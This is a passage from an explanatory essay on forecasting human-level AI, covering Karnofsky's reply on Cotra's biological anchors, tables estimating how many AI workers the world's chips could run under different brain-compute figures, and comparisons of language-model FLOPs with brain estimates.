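In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that Cotra's model gives a soft upper bound on when human-level AI will arrive. Once a project can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, he argues, somebody will probably succeed that way or by a cheaper route. The forecast can therefore be useful even if the first human-level AI works nothing like a brain. He adds that readers drew very different dates from the same report. His own median was 40 years away,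 and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all, and he suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving at around the level of "GPT-4". Models have instead kept improving as they were scaled up, though his broader expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 has held up better.

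If Karnofsky's reading is right, an inflated brain figure still gives a valid upper bound, but a loose one that puts the date later than necessary. Used as a central estimate, the same figure biases the forecast towards late dates. A conservative hardware estimate, as Kurzweil considered 10^16 to be, is therefore a poor basis for preparing for early AI.

### How many workers the chips could run

Once an AI can do a person's job, its effect depends partly on how many copies can run at once. If no such system exists yet, a forecaster can divide the world's computing power by the brain figure:

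**number of workers = total FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per worker**

The sales in Epoch AI's table for 2023 to 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 22 million H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 2.2×10^22 FLOP/s. Even if sales only stayed at their late-2025 level, they would roughly double the total by the end of 2026.

The middle column below assumes that every chip runs AI workers at its full rated speed. For illustration, the last column assumes that half the chips are busy with other things and the rest reach 30% of their rated speed. It also counts full-time jobs, because a program can work 168 hours a week and a person works about 40.

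| FLOP/s per worker | Workers at full rated speed | Full-time jobs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 220 million | 140 million |
| 10^15 | 22 million | 14 million |
| 10^16 | 2.2 million | 1.4 million |

The figure in the top row is close to the size of the US workforce, while the one in the bottom row is closer to the workforce of one large city. They would lead to quite different forecasts of wages or the speed of research. The difference wouldn't last forever, though. The chips sold in 2025 had about three times the total performance of those sold in 2024, and if the whole stock tripled each year, it would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years.

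Every row is based on the assumptions that software exists which can do a person's work with a brain's worth of FLOPs, and that memory is not a limit. With 10^14 bytes per brain and 80 gigabytes per chip, 22 million H100s could store only about 18,000 different brains, whatever the firing rate. Identical copies of one AI need much less memory, because many copies can share one set of weights stored on a group of chips, with some extra memory for what each copy is working on.

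### Forecasting with AI systems to measure

By late 2026, AI systems match or exceed experts at many tasks, and forecasters can extrapolate from their performance. A widely used measure from METR, a research organisation, compares AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In Astral Codex Ten's account of early 2026, AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was approaching those that take a day, which ruled out the shortest of Cotra's horizons. According to the same article, current forecasts for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. An analyst who reran a successor to Cotra's model with measured growth rates got 2030.

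The brain figure matters less in such forecasts. It can still serve as a rough check on whether a proposed training requirement is absurd. It is also one way to guess how much more efficient AI could become, but only for someone who already trusts the figure.

To estimate how many AI workers a given amount of hardware could run, a forecaster can now use the computing power that an actual model needs. A language model does about two FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it multiplies by each parameter and adds the result. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs roughly 2×10^12 FLOP/s to run at a human reading speed of about five tokens a second.

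The companies behind the strongest current models don't publish their sizes, so any figure for them is a guess. Suppose such a model uses between 100 billion and a trillion parameters for each token:

| Speed | FLOP/s with 100 billion parameters | FLOP/s with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens a second | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| 100 tokens a second | 2×10^13 | 2×10^14 |

Long documents raise these figures, because the model also compares each new token with earlier ones, but one copy would probably still run on far less than 10^16 FLOP/s.

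If a model of this size matches an expert at some task, then that many FLOP/s are enough for the task at that speed. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, engineers have built a second bridge and can count its bricks, but the count doesn't tell them how many bricks the old bridge is worth. As with the estimates from image recognition, nobody knows what share of the brain's activity goes to the task. The model's success also doesn't show that the same number of FLOP/s would be enough for everything else a person can do.

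Comparing speeds can also mislead, because a model may generate many tokens before it reaches an answer. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters uses 2×10^19 FLOP to produce ten million tokens on a job that takes an expert eight hours. Over those eight hours, a brain at 10^14 FLOP/s would use about 3×10^18 FLOP, and one at 10^16 FLOP/s would use about 3×10^20. The model would therefore use about seven times as much computation as the expert's brain on the lower figure, and about a fourteenth as much on the higher one. The comparison can't show which brain figure is right, because its result depends on which one we assume.
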